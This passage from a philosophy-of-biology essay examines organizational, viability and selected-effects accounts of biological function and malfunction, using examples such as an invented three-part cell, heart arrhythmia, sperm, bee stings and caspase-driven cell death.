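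Montévil and Mossio count only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the best available description as a closed system. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but they belong to a larger set and so don't form a closed system of their own. Montévil and Mossio admit that nobody has a complete list of an organism's constraints. Bich reports in *Biological Organization* (2024) that Cusimano and Sterner go further and doubt that there is only one way to identify constraints. On their view, whether a system is closed depends on the problem the investigator is trying to solve. The definition leaves the investigator to choose which process to describe, but once she has chosen, whether a structure alters the process and survives it is a matter of fact.

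### A cell with three constraints

An invented cell, much simpler than any real one, shows how the definitions work. A template sets the order in which building blocks join to form an enzyme. The enzyme turns food into membrane molecules. The membrane concentrates the small molecules that form new templates, and the cell can copy its templates only where those molecules are concentrated. The durations and lifetimes below are assumptions.

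| Constraint | Process it channels | Time the process takes | Average lifetime | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | assembly of an enzyme | 1 minute | 100 hours | membrane |
| Enzyme | production of a membrane molecule | 1 second | 1 hour | template |
| Membrane | copying of a template | 10 minutes | 10 hours | enzyme |

Each structure lasts much longer than the process it channels, so each is a constraint at the timescale of that process. Each also wears out eventually, and the cell can replace it only with the help of one of the others. The template helps produce the enzyme, the enzyme helps produce the membrane, and the membrane helps produce new templates, so the set is closed.

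The enzyme takes a minute to assemble and does its work in a second, whereas each membrane molecule takes a second to make and the copying that the membrane supports takes ten minutes. Montévil and Mossio hold that every closed set must include both constraints that take longer to produce than the processes they channel and constraints that take less time. In a simple ring, this is because each constraint's production takes as long as the process channelled by the constraint before it. The times here are one minute, one second, ten minutes and then one minute again, and a series that returns to its starting value cannot only rise or only fall.

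Now suppose a poison blocks the enzymes, which cuts the link between enzyme and membrane. Assume that parts break down at random, that each part is produced in proportion to the amount of the part it depends on, and that the membrane starts to leak small molecules once half of it has gone. For about seven hours, the cell keeps making enzymes and copying templates as before. Then the membrane leaks and copying stops. After another 69 hours, half of the templates have gone, and the number of enzymes has fallen with them.

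Cutting a different link changes how quickly the parts disappear. If the cell can no longer use its templates to make enzymes, it loses half of its enzymes within 42 minutes, and its membrane begins to leak after about eight hours. If the membrane fails to hold in the small molecules but is otherwise sound, the cell loses half of its templates after 69 hours and half of its membrane after about 81. In each case the other two links still work at first, but all three parts eventually disappear.

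Suppose finally that a chemist rescues the cell with the faulty membrane by adding fresh templates every day. The enzyme still depends on the template, and the membrane on the enzyme, but nothing in the cell now depends on the membrane. No closed set remains, so on this account none of the three parts has a function, even though the enzyme does what it did before. Anyone who thinks the enzyme is still *for* making membrane will count this against the account.

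### Two questions and one loop

Mossio and colleagues say that every function explains both why a part is there and what it is for. The heart is there because it pumps, since the body that maintains it would otherwise die. It is for pumping because pumping maintains the body. This account satisfies Wright's definition without mentioning ancestors. It also seems to explain a part's presence, as the selected-effects account does, while focusing on the part's present contribution, as the causal-role account does.

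Rosen proposed that in an organism, if X produces Y by channelling a process, then Y is also the purpose of X, because Y contributes to X's existence. Mossio and Bich explain that this does not require effects to precede their causes, because closure describes which things depend on which, but not when. Once timing is included, the heart's earlier beating helps to explain its presence.

The answer to "why is it there?" therefore also depends on history, although a much shorter history than natural selection involves. In the invented cell, today's enzymes exist because earlier enzymes made the membrane that allowed the cell to copy its templates, which is a separate fact from what today's enzymes do now. This resembles Millikan's view that an item has a function because it is a copy of earlier items that did the same thing, except that the copying happens within one individual. If Bickhard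 is right that past events matter only through what they leave in the present, this applies to yesterday's enzymes as well as to ancestral hearts.

The loop also doesn't explain everything people often want to know when they ask why a part is there. It explains why this heart persists and why short-lived parts are replaced. It doesn't explain why zebras have stripes and horses do not, or why vertebrates have hearts instead of some other pump. These questions are about populations, and selection is the natural place to look for an answer.

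Even for the persistence of a part in one individual, the explanation works much better for hearts than for eyes. If a person goes blind, her body usually continues to supply her eyes with blood. Her eyes outlast her earlier regime, so their ability to see was not what kept them in existence. A defender could reply that sight improves her chances of survival, and therefore her eyes' chances too. That is probably true, but it means that her eyes persist because of sight only in a weak sense. The reply is also open to McLaughlin's objection to the propensity account, that slight benefits are too easy to find.

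The formal definition has a related gap. Suppose two constraints maintain each other, two others do the same, and a fifth depends on the first pair and helps maintain the second. The five meet all the conditions for closure. They cannot be divided into two closed sets, because the fifth must be in the same set as both the first pair, which maintains it, and the second pair, which depends on it. But the fifth does nothing, even indirectly, to maintain itself, so its activity cannot explain why it is there. The definition could rule this out by requiring each constraint to contribute, through the others, to its own maintenance.

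The later version is an improvement in one respect. C2 refers to the production as well as the maintenance of a part, which is a problem for a transplanted heart, because it grew in somebody else's body, and for Swampman's heart, which lightning produced. Montévil and Mossio count repair as well as replacement, so a body that keeps a heart in working order can satisfy their definition wherever the heart came from.

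### Regulation

No real cell makes everything all the time, as the invented cell does. Bich argues that closure, which describes how parts produce and repair one another, is too narrow to explain how organisms maintain themselves. Bich thinks regulation is involved in everything an organism does, whereas earlier versions of the theory treated it as an extra capacity for dealing with disturbances.

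Regulation, in his sense, adjusts the activity of constraints to the organism's internal state and its surroundings. An enzyme acts directly on a chemical reaction, whereas regulation determines whether, when and how much the enzyme acts. For example, a cell makes ATP from glucose when it is low on ATP and needs energy. It also lacks the space and energy to make every protein it can make at once, so it has to switch their production on and off. The tumbling of Bickhard's bacterium is a behavioural example of regulation.

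Bich's clearest case is the bacterium *Synechococcus*, which lives by photosynthesis but also fixes nitrogen, converting nitrogen gas into compounds it can use. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which is toxic to nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. The bacterium's internal clock follows the cycle of light and dark and activates different genes at different times, so the bacterium photosynthesizes by day and fixes nitrogen by night. A cell with the same parts but no clock might poison its nitrogenase. A diagram of closure could correctly show how the cell produces all the parts involved, but not why the two activities don't interfere with each other.

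*Synechococcus* doesn't fix nitrogen at noon, so whatever fixes it at night contributes nothing at that moment. Montévil and Mossio can still give it a function, because they describe closure over a period long enough to include all the relevant processes. In an adult mammal, these processes take anywhere from fractions of a second to a large part of its life. For this bacterium, the period has to include at least one night.

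Bich concludes that closure and regulation have to be understood together. He quotes Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas, who warn that without metabolic regulation an organism would collapse "into a mass of unregulated reactions". His examples make a strong case that actual organisms need regulation to survive, but they give less reason to make regulation a condition for having a function. If a simple cell lived in constant surroundings and its processes happened not to interfere with one another, its membrane could help maintain the parts that maintain it without any regulation.

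## Malfunction without selection history

The selected-effects account has no trouble with a heart that has stopped, because the heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did. The organizational account ties a part's function to what the part contributes now, which makes broken parts a problem:

1. A part has the function of doing F only if, by doing F, it helps to maintain the organization that maintains it.
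2. A malfunctioning part has the function of doing F but does not do F.
3. A part that does not do F does not help to maintain anything by doing F.
4. So a part that does not do F does not have the function of doing F, and cannot be malfunctioning.

Millikan made this argument against Cummins. Partial failure raises the opposite problem. As Barandiaran (2025) points out in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, if norms are only the limits within which an organism stays alive, none of its parts can malfunction until it dies.

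A dangerous disorder of the heart's rhythm shows both difficulties. Suppose a woman's heart beats 75 times a minute at rest and pumps 70 millilitres of blood with each beat, a little over 5 litres a minute. During an attack of ventricular tachycardia, the main pumping chambers contract too fast to fill properly. At 200 beats a minute and 15 millilitres a beat, the heart pumps only 3 litres a minute, and she feels faint. The rhythm may then break down into ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps almost no blood. She will die within minutes unless an electric shock restores a normal rhythm.

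Condition C1 in Mossio and colleagues' definition requires a part to contribute to the organization. The heart meets this condition when it pumps 3 litres a minute, since the patient would die sooner without that flow. It does not meet it when it is fibrillating, so if C1 applies to this heart at that moment, pumping is no longer its function, though a cardiologist would say the heart was failing in both cases.

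The difficulty matters for medicine because many philosophers want to define disease without appealing to people's values. Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, note that such definitions generally require some part of the organism to fail in one of its functions. *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017) defends the view that an organism is in a pathological state only if something has gone wrong for it biologically. If no part can malfunction, such definitions imply that nobody is ever ill. Boorse's definition avoids this by comparing a part with the average for people of the same age and sex. But parts vary in how efficiently they work, and Saborido and Moreno, following Peter Schwartz, object that statistics alone cannot show at what level of efficiency disease begins.

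Error in representation raises the same problem for anyone who derives content from function. If the frog's prey-catching state lost its function whenever there was no insect in front of the frog, it would lose its content too, and would then be meaningless instead of false. Nothing in the frog has to be broken for it to snap at a pellet, but the state's function has to survive the failure. (Bickhard explains error differently, through anticipations that turn out to be wrong.)

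### Hearts as a type

Mossio and colleagues assign functions to types of part within a class of systems, such as human beings. They hold that a dysfunctional part meets C2 and C3 but not C1. The fibrillating heart fits this description, since the woman's body kept it supplied until a moment ago but it now contributes nothing. It is still a token of the type "human heart", and human bodies maintain themselves with hearts that pump, so it falls short of the standard for its type. Mossio and colleagues add that a judgement of dysfunction is always relative to a regime of self-maintenance, which is one of the ways members of the class can keep themselves going.

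To apply this answer, we have to know that the quivering organ is a heart, and we cannot identify it by its pumping because it is not pumping. We might identify it by its structure and position in the body, which are facts about the present. We also have to know what hearts contribute in bodies of this class. We cannot learn that from the dying woman's present condition, although we might from her condition an hour earlier. A baby whose heart has never worked properly has no healthy past, so the standard has to come from other people.

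People alive now would usually be enough, but not always. Suppose an infection destroys the retinas of every monkey of some species. If the class includes only living monkeys, no member gets around by sight, and Mossio and colleagues would have to treat the eyes like any trait that has become useless, which on their view only *had* a function. To call the eyes diseased, they would have to include earlier monkeys in the class. The appeal to types thus brings in facts about past systems, so the norm no longer comes only from what this system is doing now. Those facts need not be about selection, because it is enough that earlier monkeys' eyes helped keep those monkeys alive.

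The answer also does little to settle whether the heart that pumps 3 litres a minute is dysfunctional. Mossio and colleagues count a part as dysfunctional when it fails to perform its function "adequately", but C1 requires only that the part contribute, and they do not specify how much it must contribute to be adequate.

### Constitutive and regulatory norms

Saborido, Moreno and Mossio judge whether a part works adequately by what regulation requires of it. When a person is in danger, the heart beats faster, the blood vessels in the muscles widen, less blood goes to the gut and the liver releases more glucose. Each part can work within a certain range, and the regulatory system, here mainly nerves and hormones, determines where in that range it must work. A part may therefore satisfy a constitutive norm by doing enough to keep the body going, but violate a regulatory norm because it can't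 work at the rate that regulation requires.

In the 2015 book that Barandiaran quotes, Moreno and Mossio illustrate this with a coronary artery, which supplies blood to the heart muscle. A stiff artery may carry enough blood at rest, but when the nervous system prepares the body to run, the heart pumps harder and the artery cannot widen enough to supply it. The book defines a malfunctioning part as one that fits the norms of the body's current organization but prevents the body from shifting to another organization when regulation requires it.

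Saborido and Moreno state the view differently, as four conditions:

- The organism's organization presupposes that the part will do F within a certain range.
- In the circumstances, the part cannot do F within that range.
- The regulatory system reacts to the failure.
- The reaction does not fully compensate for the failure.

Saborido and Moreno give a very irregular heartbeat as one example, and the conditions fit the woman's tachycardia well. Her heart cannot supply the 5 litres a minute that her body presupposes. Her blood vessels tighten and she has to sit down, which helps keep her alive, but she cannot run or climb stairs. The heart therefore malfunctions while still contributing. Saborido and Moreno emphasize that one can establish this by analysing the individual's current organization, without comparing her heart with anyone else's.

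The requirement that compensation be incomplete has an awkward consequence in their example of aortic stenosis, a disease in which the valve between the heart and the body's main artery gradually narrows. The valve's opening is normally 3 to 4 square centimetres, and circulation is almost undisturbed until less than a third of that remains. The left side of the heart then has to generate extra pressure to force blood through, as much as 70 millimetres of mercury when the opening is down to 0.6 square centimetres. Its muscular wall thickens, which can keep the flow normal for years. Saborido and Moreno hold that there is no malfunction as long as the body makes up for the narrowing, but it seems more natural to say that the valve is failing and the muscle is compensating for it.

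Barandiaran argues that the two-level account, as defined in the book, is both too narrow and needlessly complicated. If the coronary artery is so stiff that it restricts blood flow even at rest, and this damages the heart over time, the artery is not malfunctioning on the book's definition, because regulation has not required a new regime. The same applies to the woman's tachycardia if it starts while she is resting. Her fibrillating heart is not malfunctioning on this definition either, because it pumps nothing and so does not even meet the constitutive norms.

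Barandiaran also objects that, on this account, the regulators themselves cannot malfunction. If the nervous system fails to trigger the stress response when there is danger, it has not violated a higher regulator's demand unless such a regulator exists. Heart rhythm disorders make this especially awkward for the account, since the fault often lies in the electrical system that controls the heartbeat and not in the muscle's ability to contract.

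Saborido and Moreno's four conditions avoid some of these objections. They do not require a shift of regime, or that the part still contribute, so they can cover tachycardia at rest and even fibrillation, provided the body reacts in the seconds before the woman collapses. But because they require a reaction, nothing counts as malfunctioning if the nerves that should react have failed, or if a kidney deteriorates without triggering any response. This is hard to accept, since a failure can be more dangerous when the body does not register it.

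The charge of needless complication concerns the reasons for having two levels of norms. Moreno and Mossio think that closure distinguishes contributing from not contributing, but not good contributions from poor ones, so they look elsewhere for a standard that comes in degrees. They also treat regulation as switching between regimes. Barandiaran replies that what one part needs from another is already a matter of degree, and that most regulation adjusts rates. Hormone levels rise and fall gradually, and the heart constantly speeds up or slows down a little. He is right that a second level of norms is unnecessary here. If the woman's body needs 5 litres of blood a minute, that need alone makes 3 litres too little. He can still accept Moreno and Mossio's view that regulation is a distinct level of *organization*.

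### A map of survival

Barandiaran's own answer comes from viability theory, which describes a living system by a few quantities, such as temperature or oxygen level, that must stay within limits for it to survive. He illustrates it with a model cell he developed with Matthew Egbert. The cell's state can be plotted on a chart, with its food supply increasing from left to right and its internal stores from bottom to top. At the bottom edge, the stores have run out and the cell is dead.

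The upper right is the viable region, where the cell has enough stores and incoming food to last indefinitely if nothing changes. The upper left is the region Barandiaran calls precarious, where the cell has stores but too little food coming in, so it is using them up and will die unless the supply increases in time. A terminal region lies lower down, where the cell is still alive but no increase in food can save it. Whether a given supply is enough depends on the stores, since the same amount of food can replenish a moderately stocked cell but be too little to save a severely depleted one.

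For each point in the precarious region, there is a minimum steady rate at which the food supply must start rising for the cell to escape. Barandiaran calls the pattern of these minimum rates the normative field. An animal close to starvation has to increase its intake much faster than one that has recently missed a meal.

The same calculation works for the woman's heart, with invented figures. Suppose that her body needs 5 litres of blood a minute and can tolerate a total shortfall of 20 litres before the damage is irreversible, ignoring its ability to extract more oxygen from slow-moving blood. She can then survive for four minutes with no flow, or ten minutes at 3 litres a minute. Let the flow be $D$ litres a minute too low, let $R$ be the further shortfall in litres that her body can tolerate, and let the flow rise steadily by $r$ litres a minute every minute. The gap closes after $D/r$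 minutes, by which time she has accumulated a further shortfall of $D^2/2r$ litres. She survives only if this is less than $R$, so $r$ must be greater than $D^2/2R$. If the attack reduces her flow to 3 litres a minute, $r$ must be greater than 0.1 at the start. After five minutes at that flow, she has used up half of her tolerance and the required rate has doubled to 0.2.

On Barandiaran's account, a part works properly when its effects push the system in the direction the field requires, and fast enough. It is subfunctional if they push in the right direction but too slowly. It malfunctions, in his narrower sense, if they push in the wrong direction or bear no regular relation to what the system needs. It is nonfunctional if it does nothing when the system needs it to act. For example, when a body is getting too cold, a part that should warm it is subfunctional if it does so too slowly,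 malfunctions if it cools the body further, and is nonfunctional if it does not respond.

The woman's heart goes through all three conditions. As the attack begins, the change of rhythm pushes the flow below what her body needs, so the heart malfunctions. The fibrillating heart is nonfunctional. The period at 3 litres a minute is harder to classify, because the answer depends on the comparison. The flow is not rising, and judged by that, the heart seems to do nothing to close the gap. Compared with having no heart, and so no flow, it is pushing in the right direction, though not far enough. Barandiaran allows either comparison, because he lets the investigator calculate the field without the part's contribution or with it fixed at some value. "Subfunctional" is surely the right description of a heart that is barely keeping someone alive, but he needs a reason to prefer the comparison that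 yields it.

This approach covers the cases that the book's definition excludes. A heart can do too little while its owner is resting, and the cells that set its rhythm can push the flow in the wrong direction, as the muscle can. Barandiaran concedes that calculating the whole field for a real organism may never be feasible, but a standard can exist even if nobody can calculate it.

### Which part is at fault

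The map can show that the woman's blood flow is too low without showing which part is causing the problem. For Christensen and Bickhard, the basic form of dysfunction is an unmet process requirement. When the heart stops, the cells no longer have the nutrients delivered and waste removed as they need, and whether the heart is doing what selection favoured is secondary. In a later paper, Christensen describes the dysfunction as a property of the whole network that disappears if an artificial heart takes over. Barandiaran finds this hard to reconcile with saying that a patient's pacemaker needs recharging *because* her heart is dysfunctional.

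He proposes changing the activity of one part at a time, within the range the part could realistically manage, to see whether this would restore what the system needs. If only a change of rhythm would bring the flow back to 5 litres a minute, the fault is in the rhythm. One can then look for its cause. If low blood potassium has disturbed the rhythm, the failure is in the heart, but the low potassium is responsible.

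A part can also be dysfunctional when another part compensates for it. When one kidney fails, the other grows and filters more blood, and total filtration may stay normal for some time. Barandiaran still counts the damaged kidney as dysfunctional, because the extra work eventually scars the healthy one, and because the blood vessels and the tubes to the bladder are laid out for two kidneys. The scarring is good evidence that the body currently needs a second kidney, but the layout is weaker evidence, since it might show only how the body developed.

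It is hard to specify what a part "could realistically manage". Suppose that scar tissue from an old heart attack limits a man's heart to 3 litres a minute. If the relevant range is what his scarred heart can do, it is already doing all it can, and we have to look elsewhere for the fault. If the range is what a healthy heart can do, we have to establish that range, usually by looking at other hearts. Barandiaran could keep searching inside the heart until he found a local repair that would restore the flow. But a mechanical pump would restore it too, and identifying the scar as the defect seems to depend on knowing how hearts are normally built.

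The viability account therefore sets its standard without using history. How much blood the man needs depends on his present state and on what would happen to him with more or less of it. Assigning the failure to a part may still require comparisons with other hearts. Saborido and Moreno also base their standard on the present, specifically on what regulation requires. The appeal to types instead bases its standard on a class of systems, and sometimes on past members of that class.

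### Degrees of dysfunction

Christensen and Bickhard claim that another advantage of norms based on survival is that they count some failures as worse than others. They argue that on the selected-effects account, mild shortsightedness is as dysfunctional as total heart failure, because all that matters is whether the part was selected for what it fails to do. On their own account, the seriousness of a failure depends on which other processes need the missing contribution. Heart failure is more serious because every process in the body depends on the cells' metabolism, which stops without blood, while poor eyesight directly affects only the activities that sight guides.

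Their example is a shortsighted primate that lives in a group. It may find less fruit and misread the others' intentions, and so lose health and status. If food is plentiful and it has high-ranking allies, it may lose very little. It can also listen more carefully for predators and watch how the rest of the group reacts. But if it fails to notice a predator in time, its shortsightedness may kill it.

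A selected-effects theorist could reply that dysfunctions can be ranked by how strongly selection has favoured the effect that is lost. Heart failure would then be worse than poor sight in primates, because selection has favoured pumping hearts in all vertebrates more strongly than sharp sight in primates. Christensen and Bickhard consider this reply and answer that the strength of selection is not part of the theory, and that adding it would still not show how the failure affects the organism that has it now. Their answer is good, because two equally shortsighted monkeys of the same species share a history of selection, but poor sight is more dangerous for one living among leopards than for one living in a zoo.

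Selected-effects theorists can make a stronger reply. Their definition determines whether a part malfunctions, but it does not imply that all malfunctions are equally serious, just as a definition of theft does not imply that stealing a pencil is as bad as emptying someone's bank account. They can also measure how far a part falls short of what selection favoured, and use ordinary physiology to find out how much harm this does. The charge that they must treat shortsightedness and heart failure as equally serious is therefore unfair. They do have to accept that the harm depends on the organism's present organization and surroundings, which on their account do not affect whether something is a malfunction.

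Measuring dysfunction by survival also has a drawback, because it makes the severity of a defect depend on the animal's surroundings. Poor eyesight puts a monkey living among leopards in more danger than a monkey in a zoo, so by this measure the first monkey's dysfunction is more serious, even though a vet would find the same defect in both animals' eyes.

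## Reproduction, cell death and the return of history

The function of sperm is among the least controversial in biology, yet sperm don't meet both C1 and C2 of the 2009 definition in either the parent or the offspring. C1 requires a part to help maintain the organization, and C2 requires the organization to help produce and maintain the part. A man's body makes his sperm, so they meet C2, but they fail C1 because they do nothing to keep him alive. A sperm that fertilizes an egg contributes to the child's organization, so it meets C1 in the child, but it fails C2 because the child's body didn't make it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) acknowledge both failures in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*.

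A worker honeybee's sting has barbs that catch in a mammal's skin, and when she pulls away, it tears out of her abdomen and she dies. Stinging may save the colony, but it destroys the organization that produced the sting.

Some parts of a cell routinely destroy it. In programmed cell death, or apoptosis, a cell takes itself apart in a regular sequence of steps. *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* (Holt 2020) examines caspase-3, one of the enzymes responsible. A healthy cell contains a DNA-cutting enzyme, CAD, bound to an inhibitor that keeps it inactive. Once activated, caspase-3 cuts the inhibitor, and the freed CAD breaks up the cell's DNA. The cell shrinks and splits into small packets, which other cells digest. Apoptosis removes the tissue between an embryo's fingers and eliminates cells with damaged DNA before they form tumours. In an adult, about 10 billion cells die this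 way every day, which balances the production of new ones. Biologists say that caspase-3 cuts the inhibitor *in order to* release CAD, and they treat it as a fault when damaged cells survive. It is hard to deny that caspase-3 has a function, even though it helps destroy the cell that maintains it.

### Counting copies

Gerhard Schlosser's definition, published in 1998, concerns the recurrence of a part instead of the upkeep of a whole system. It applies to systems that pass through repeating cycles of states and so remain stable for some time. In such a system, F is a function of X if and only if

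1. X is directly necessary, in certain circumstances, for F to occur a little later,
2. F is indirectly necessary, in certain circumstances, for X to be present later still, and
3. the causal relations between them are complex.

Schlosser treats a part's persistence and its reappearance in offspring alike, because X stands for a type of part and he thinks a single token can't reproduce itself anyway. For example, there is still a heart an hour later because the heart pumps, and there is semen again a generation later, in a son, because semen fertilized an egg. Peter McLaughlin's 2001 account is similar. X has the function F if X does or enables F, F is good for some system, and F contributes to producing or reproducing X by being good for that system. McLaughlin also allows the new X to be in a new body.

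Saborido and colleagues object that theories of this kind might assign functions to a cancerous tumour, which reproduces itself at the body's expense. The objection is more serious for Schlosser than for McLaughlin, who can reply that the tumour isn't good for the patient. But McLaughlin then has to explain why the tumour isn't a system with a good of its own.

Craig Delancey argued in 2006 that Schlosser's "complex" relations hide the difference between maintaining a heart in one animal and producing a second animal with its own semen. He therefore defined two kinds of function. A part has a *self-sustaining* function when its effect helps sustain that same token later, within a single complex system. It has a *self-reproducing* function when its effect helps establish a different token of the same type, in the same system or another system of the same type. Pumping is a function of the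 heart in both senses, since animals without working hearts leave no offspring.

The split gives semen a function but loses the explanation that made the organizational account attractive. A heart persists partly because of what that heart has done. Nothing a man's semen has done explains why it exists, so a self-reproducing function can explain its presence only through what other semen did, which is close to Millikan's appeal to copying.

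Holt nevertheless recommends Delancey's account for cell death. Her example is a cell that would have become a fatal tumour. By killing it, caspase-3 keeps the person alive, so their body can make more caspase-3. But hardly any of the 10 billion cells that die each day would have killed anyone. If one of them had survived, the body would almost certainly have kept making caspase-3, so in most cases the enzyme's work isn't necessary for any later caspase-3. Delancey's definition, as stated, gives it no function in those cases either.

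### One organization in two bodies

Christensen and Bickhard count species and lineages as self-maintaining systems. On their view, sperm have a function because they help to maintain the species. Delancey doubts that a species is the right kind of system, because it has no clear boundary or stable form and it is hard to see how its own organization unifies it. Saborido and colleagues share this doubt. They think an ecosystem is a better candidate, because its members depend on one another, but they deny that sperm get their function from any larger collective.

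Saborido and colleagues start from the fact that a man of fifty contains little of the matter he contained at five, and that his size and shape have changed. If each stage of his life were a separate system, his heart on Monday would be keeping a different system alive on Tuesday, and no system would ever maintain itself. An organizational theory therefore needs a criterion for when two stages belong to the same organization. They propose that two stages do when the earlier one causally transmits its organization to the later one through a continuous material connection.

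Parent and child meet this criterion too. The philosopher James Griesemer emphasizes that some of the parent's matter becomes part of the offspring, so reproduction involves more than copying a form. Saborido and colleagues conclude that parent and offspring together form one self-maintaining organization, which outlasts either of them. Sperm come from this "encompassing" organization and help to continue it, so they meet C1 and C2 within a single system. Saborido and colleagues say the choice between considering the man alone and considering him together with his child is only a question of "zooming".

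The proposal is persuasive for bacteria. A cell that makes its components faster than they decay will grow and divide, and one that makes them more slowly will disintegrate. To maintain itself without reproducing, a cell would have to make components exactly as fast as they decay, which Saborido and colleagues consider very unlikely. When a bacterium divides, all its material goes into the daughter cells and nothing is left behind to die, so reproduction looks like a way for the bacterium to continue.

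It is much less persuasive for mammals. A father contributes one cell to his child, and the two can live side by side for decades. Each child has two parents and may have brothers and sisters, who overlap with the parents in the same way. If we follow the material connections from relative to relative, we soon include cousins, and eventually every related organism. Saborido and colleagues can stop at two generations because they let the choice of system depend on the function to be explained. This gives the investigator a freedom that Montévil and Mossio tried to restrict by counting only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints as closed.

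Mutual dependence is itself a problem, because the child's heart would not exist without the father, but the father's heart does not depend on the child. The dependence is mutual only if the father's parts and the child's parts count as the same parts. Saborido and colleagues accept this and say that reproductive traits in parent and offspring can count as the same token, just as a heart does at different ages, though perhaps only for the purpose of identifying functions. But there is independent evidence that a heart remains the same organ, since one could in principle watch it continuously from childhood to old age. There is no such evidence for a father's sperm and his son's sperm, which count as the same only if one already accepts the theory.

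The bee's sting needs a different system, most obviously the colony, because workers rarely have offspring. Workers feed the brood and defend the nest, and the queen lays the eggs that become new workers with new stings. The contributors to this loop are distinct and exist at the same time, so nobody has to count a mother and her daughter as one organism.

Holt argues that the organizational account can't explain cell death by appealing to the body, the obvious larger system. She points out that Montévil and Mossio count whole populations of cells, not single cells, as constraints in a multicellular organism, so a single molecule of caspase-3 is far too small to count. Her main objection is that even a population of caspases wouldn't form a loop with the body, because caspases help the body by destroying themselves. She also asks why, if caspase-3 has its function because of what it does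 for the body, the same isn't true of every other part of the cell.

Her main objection would also deny a function to the enzymes in the invented cell with three constraints. These enzymes do little for their own survival, but they have a function because their work helps the cell replace them. The body likewise replaces dead cells with new ones that contain caspase-3, and it could not do this for long if damaged cells never died. Other parts of the cell, such as the membrane, can have one function in maintaining the cell and another in maintaining the body. Maintaining the cell can also conflict with maintaining the body, as when a mutation that blocks cell death in a tumour serves the tumour cell and harms the patient. This is no more contradictory than Bickhard's example of the parasite's heart.

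Her point about size is harder to answer, since biologists say that this molecule has a function. The embryo's fingers are also a problem for the account, because the tissue between them dies once and the body doesn't replace it, so no loop closes within that individual. In some single-celled algae, a dying cell helps neighbours of its own species and harms those of other species. The death can't serve a larger body, so a theorist has to appeal to a group of relatives, and Delancey's doubts about species then apply.

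### The donkey's ancestors

In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez argue that the encompassing system brings back the kind of theory it was supposed to replace, an etiological account, on which a part's function causally explains why the part exists. Their example is a donkey's semen, whose function has to come from an organization that semen helps to maintain. This donkey's semen did not help to produce itself, but the semen of earlier donkeys helped to produce it, by producing this donkey's ancestors. So the semen has its function because semen helped those ancestors to reproduce, which explains why the donkey has semen now.

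If they are right, Bickhard's complaint that historical functions are causally idle applies to the organizational account as well, because it no longer matters whether this donkey's semen can fertilize anything. Artiga and Martínez add that the conclusion also applies to other organs. Donkeys' hearts have helped donkeys to reproduce too, and they see no principled reason why lineage should determine the function of semen but not of hearts. This step is weaker than the rest, because a heart takes part in both a loop within one animal and a loop that spans generations, and an organizational theorist can hold that the first is enough to give it a function.

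The argument also doesn't turn the organizational account into a selected-effects account, although it makes the two more alike. Selection requires variants that differ in how well they reproduce. Suppose every donkey that ever lived had equally good semen. Selection would never have favoured one donkey's semen over another's, but semen would still have carried the organization from each generation to the next. Semen would therefore have a function on the encompassing account, whereas a strict selected-effects theorist would have to look for selection among the donkey's remote ancestors.

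In their reply, *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) agree that their account is etiological, since they have always presented it as a version of Wright's definition. They deny that it is backward-looking, because closure leaves out the order of events. The heart maintains the lungs and the lungs later maintain the heart, but this chain becomes a circle only when somebody recognizes a recurring pattern and ignores when each event happened. They conclude that describing a system's closure requires observing it for some time, but that a part can acquire a function without first acting for some time. They even allow functions that a part performs only once in the history of life.

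They also distinguish the encompassing organization from a lineage, even if the same animals belong to both. Animals form a lineage because some produce others, but they form an encompassing organization because the same dependences among constraints recur. For this purpose, it doesn't matter where one animal ends and the next begins.

But leaving dates out of a description doesn't remove time from what it describes, so we can reasonably ask which events make it true that a donkey's semen is part of a closed organization.

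Imagine a donkey that comes together by chance, as Swampman did, and fathers a daughter. His body produced his semen, and his semen helped to continue his organization in her. C1 and C2 both hold in the system formed by father and daughter, although no earlier semen was involved. Mossio and Saborido are therefore right that their conditions, as written, don't require a past contribution. But this semen isn't there because of anything semen did, so it fails the first part of Wright's definition if "is there" refers to the present. Mossio and Saborido reply that Wright's phrase can also mean that X *will* be there, or *would* be there, and that their account is compatible with all these readings.

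Each reading has a problem. If the past contribution counts, Artiga and Martínez are right about semen. If the actual future contribution counts, only the few sperm that fertilize an egg have a function. If it is enough that the sperm *would* contribute in suitable circumstances, the account resembles Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity theory and has the same problem of saying which circumstances are suitable. Mossio and Saborido don't choose among the three, and they leave open whether functions belong to tokens or types. Their reply thus shows that the account can avoid appealing to the past, but not that it can do so and still explain why this donkey has semen.

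### History in the other theories

Other theories of function besides the organizational one have also been accused of tacitly relying on history. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that all the main rivals of the selected-effects account depend on the past to distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction. A theory that called every effect of a part its function would avoid history, but it could do neither.

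Garson's clearest case is Boorse, who defines a part's physiological function as what parts of its type typically contribute to survival and reproduction in a group of the same species, age and sex. If a disease spread to almost everyone, a feeble contribution would become typical, and nobody would count as ill. Boorse avoids this by measuring what is typical over a period longer than "a lifetime or two", perhaps millennia. Garson infers that, on Boorse's theory, a lion that came into existence by chance would have no functional parts, although Boorse had used such examples against historical theories.

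Bigelow and Pargetter define a part's function by what it tends to do in its owner's natural habitat. If the habitat changes suddenly, they say, "natural habitat" still refers to the old one for a while. A polar bear's natural habitat would still be the ice after the ice had melted, and Garson can't see what would make this so except that polar bears thrived there in the past. Causal-role theorists need a standard for calling a part broken, and they usually appeal to what other parts of the same type do. If every heart failed at once, they would have to include earlier hearts in the comparison, as Boorse does. Some of them appeal instead to what people want from a part. Garson objects that his hands don't malfunction by lacking retractable metal claws, even though he would like to have them.

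Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, answers that Garson misreads Boorse and Cummins. In his view, Boorse defines a function as a contribution to a goal and uses typicality only to define a *normal* function. The word "normal" brings in history, as it would in "normal behaviour", without making function or behaviour itself historical. Conley also distinguishes a narrow demand, that the definition of function itself yield the notions of accident and malfunction, from a broad one, that a philosopher only explain somehow why scientists use these notions. Davies meets the broad demand by arguing that people who call a part defective are projecting their own expectations onto it. The narrow demand begs the question against Boorse, Cummins and Davies, who would all reject it.

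Conley is right about where the history belongs in Boorse's theory, and this matters to anyone who wants functions to explain how a body works now. He concedes that history may still be necessary to explain malfunction. He also sets the propensity theory aside because he suspects Garson is right about it.

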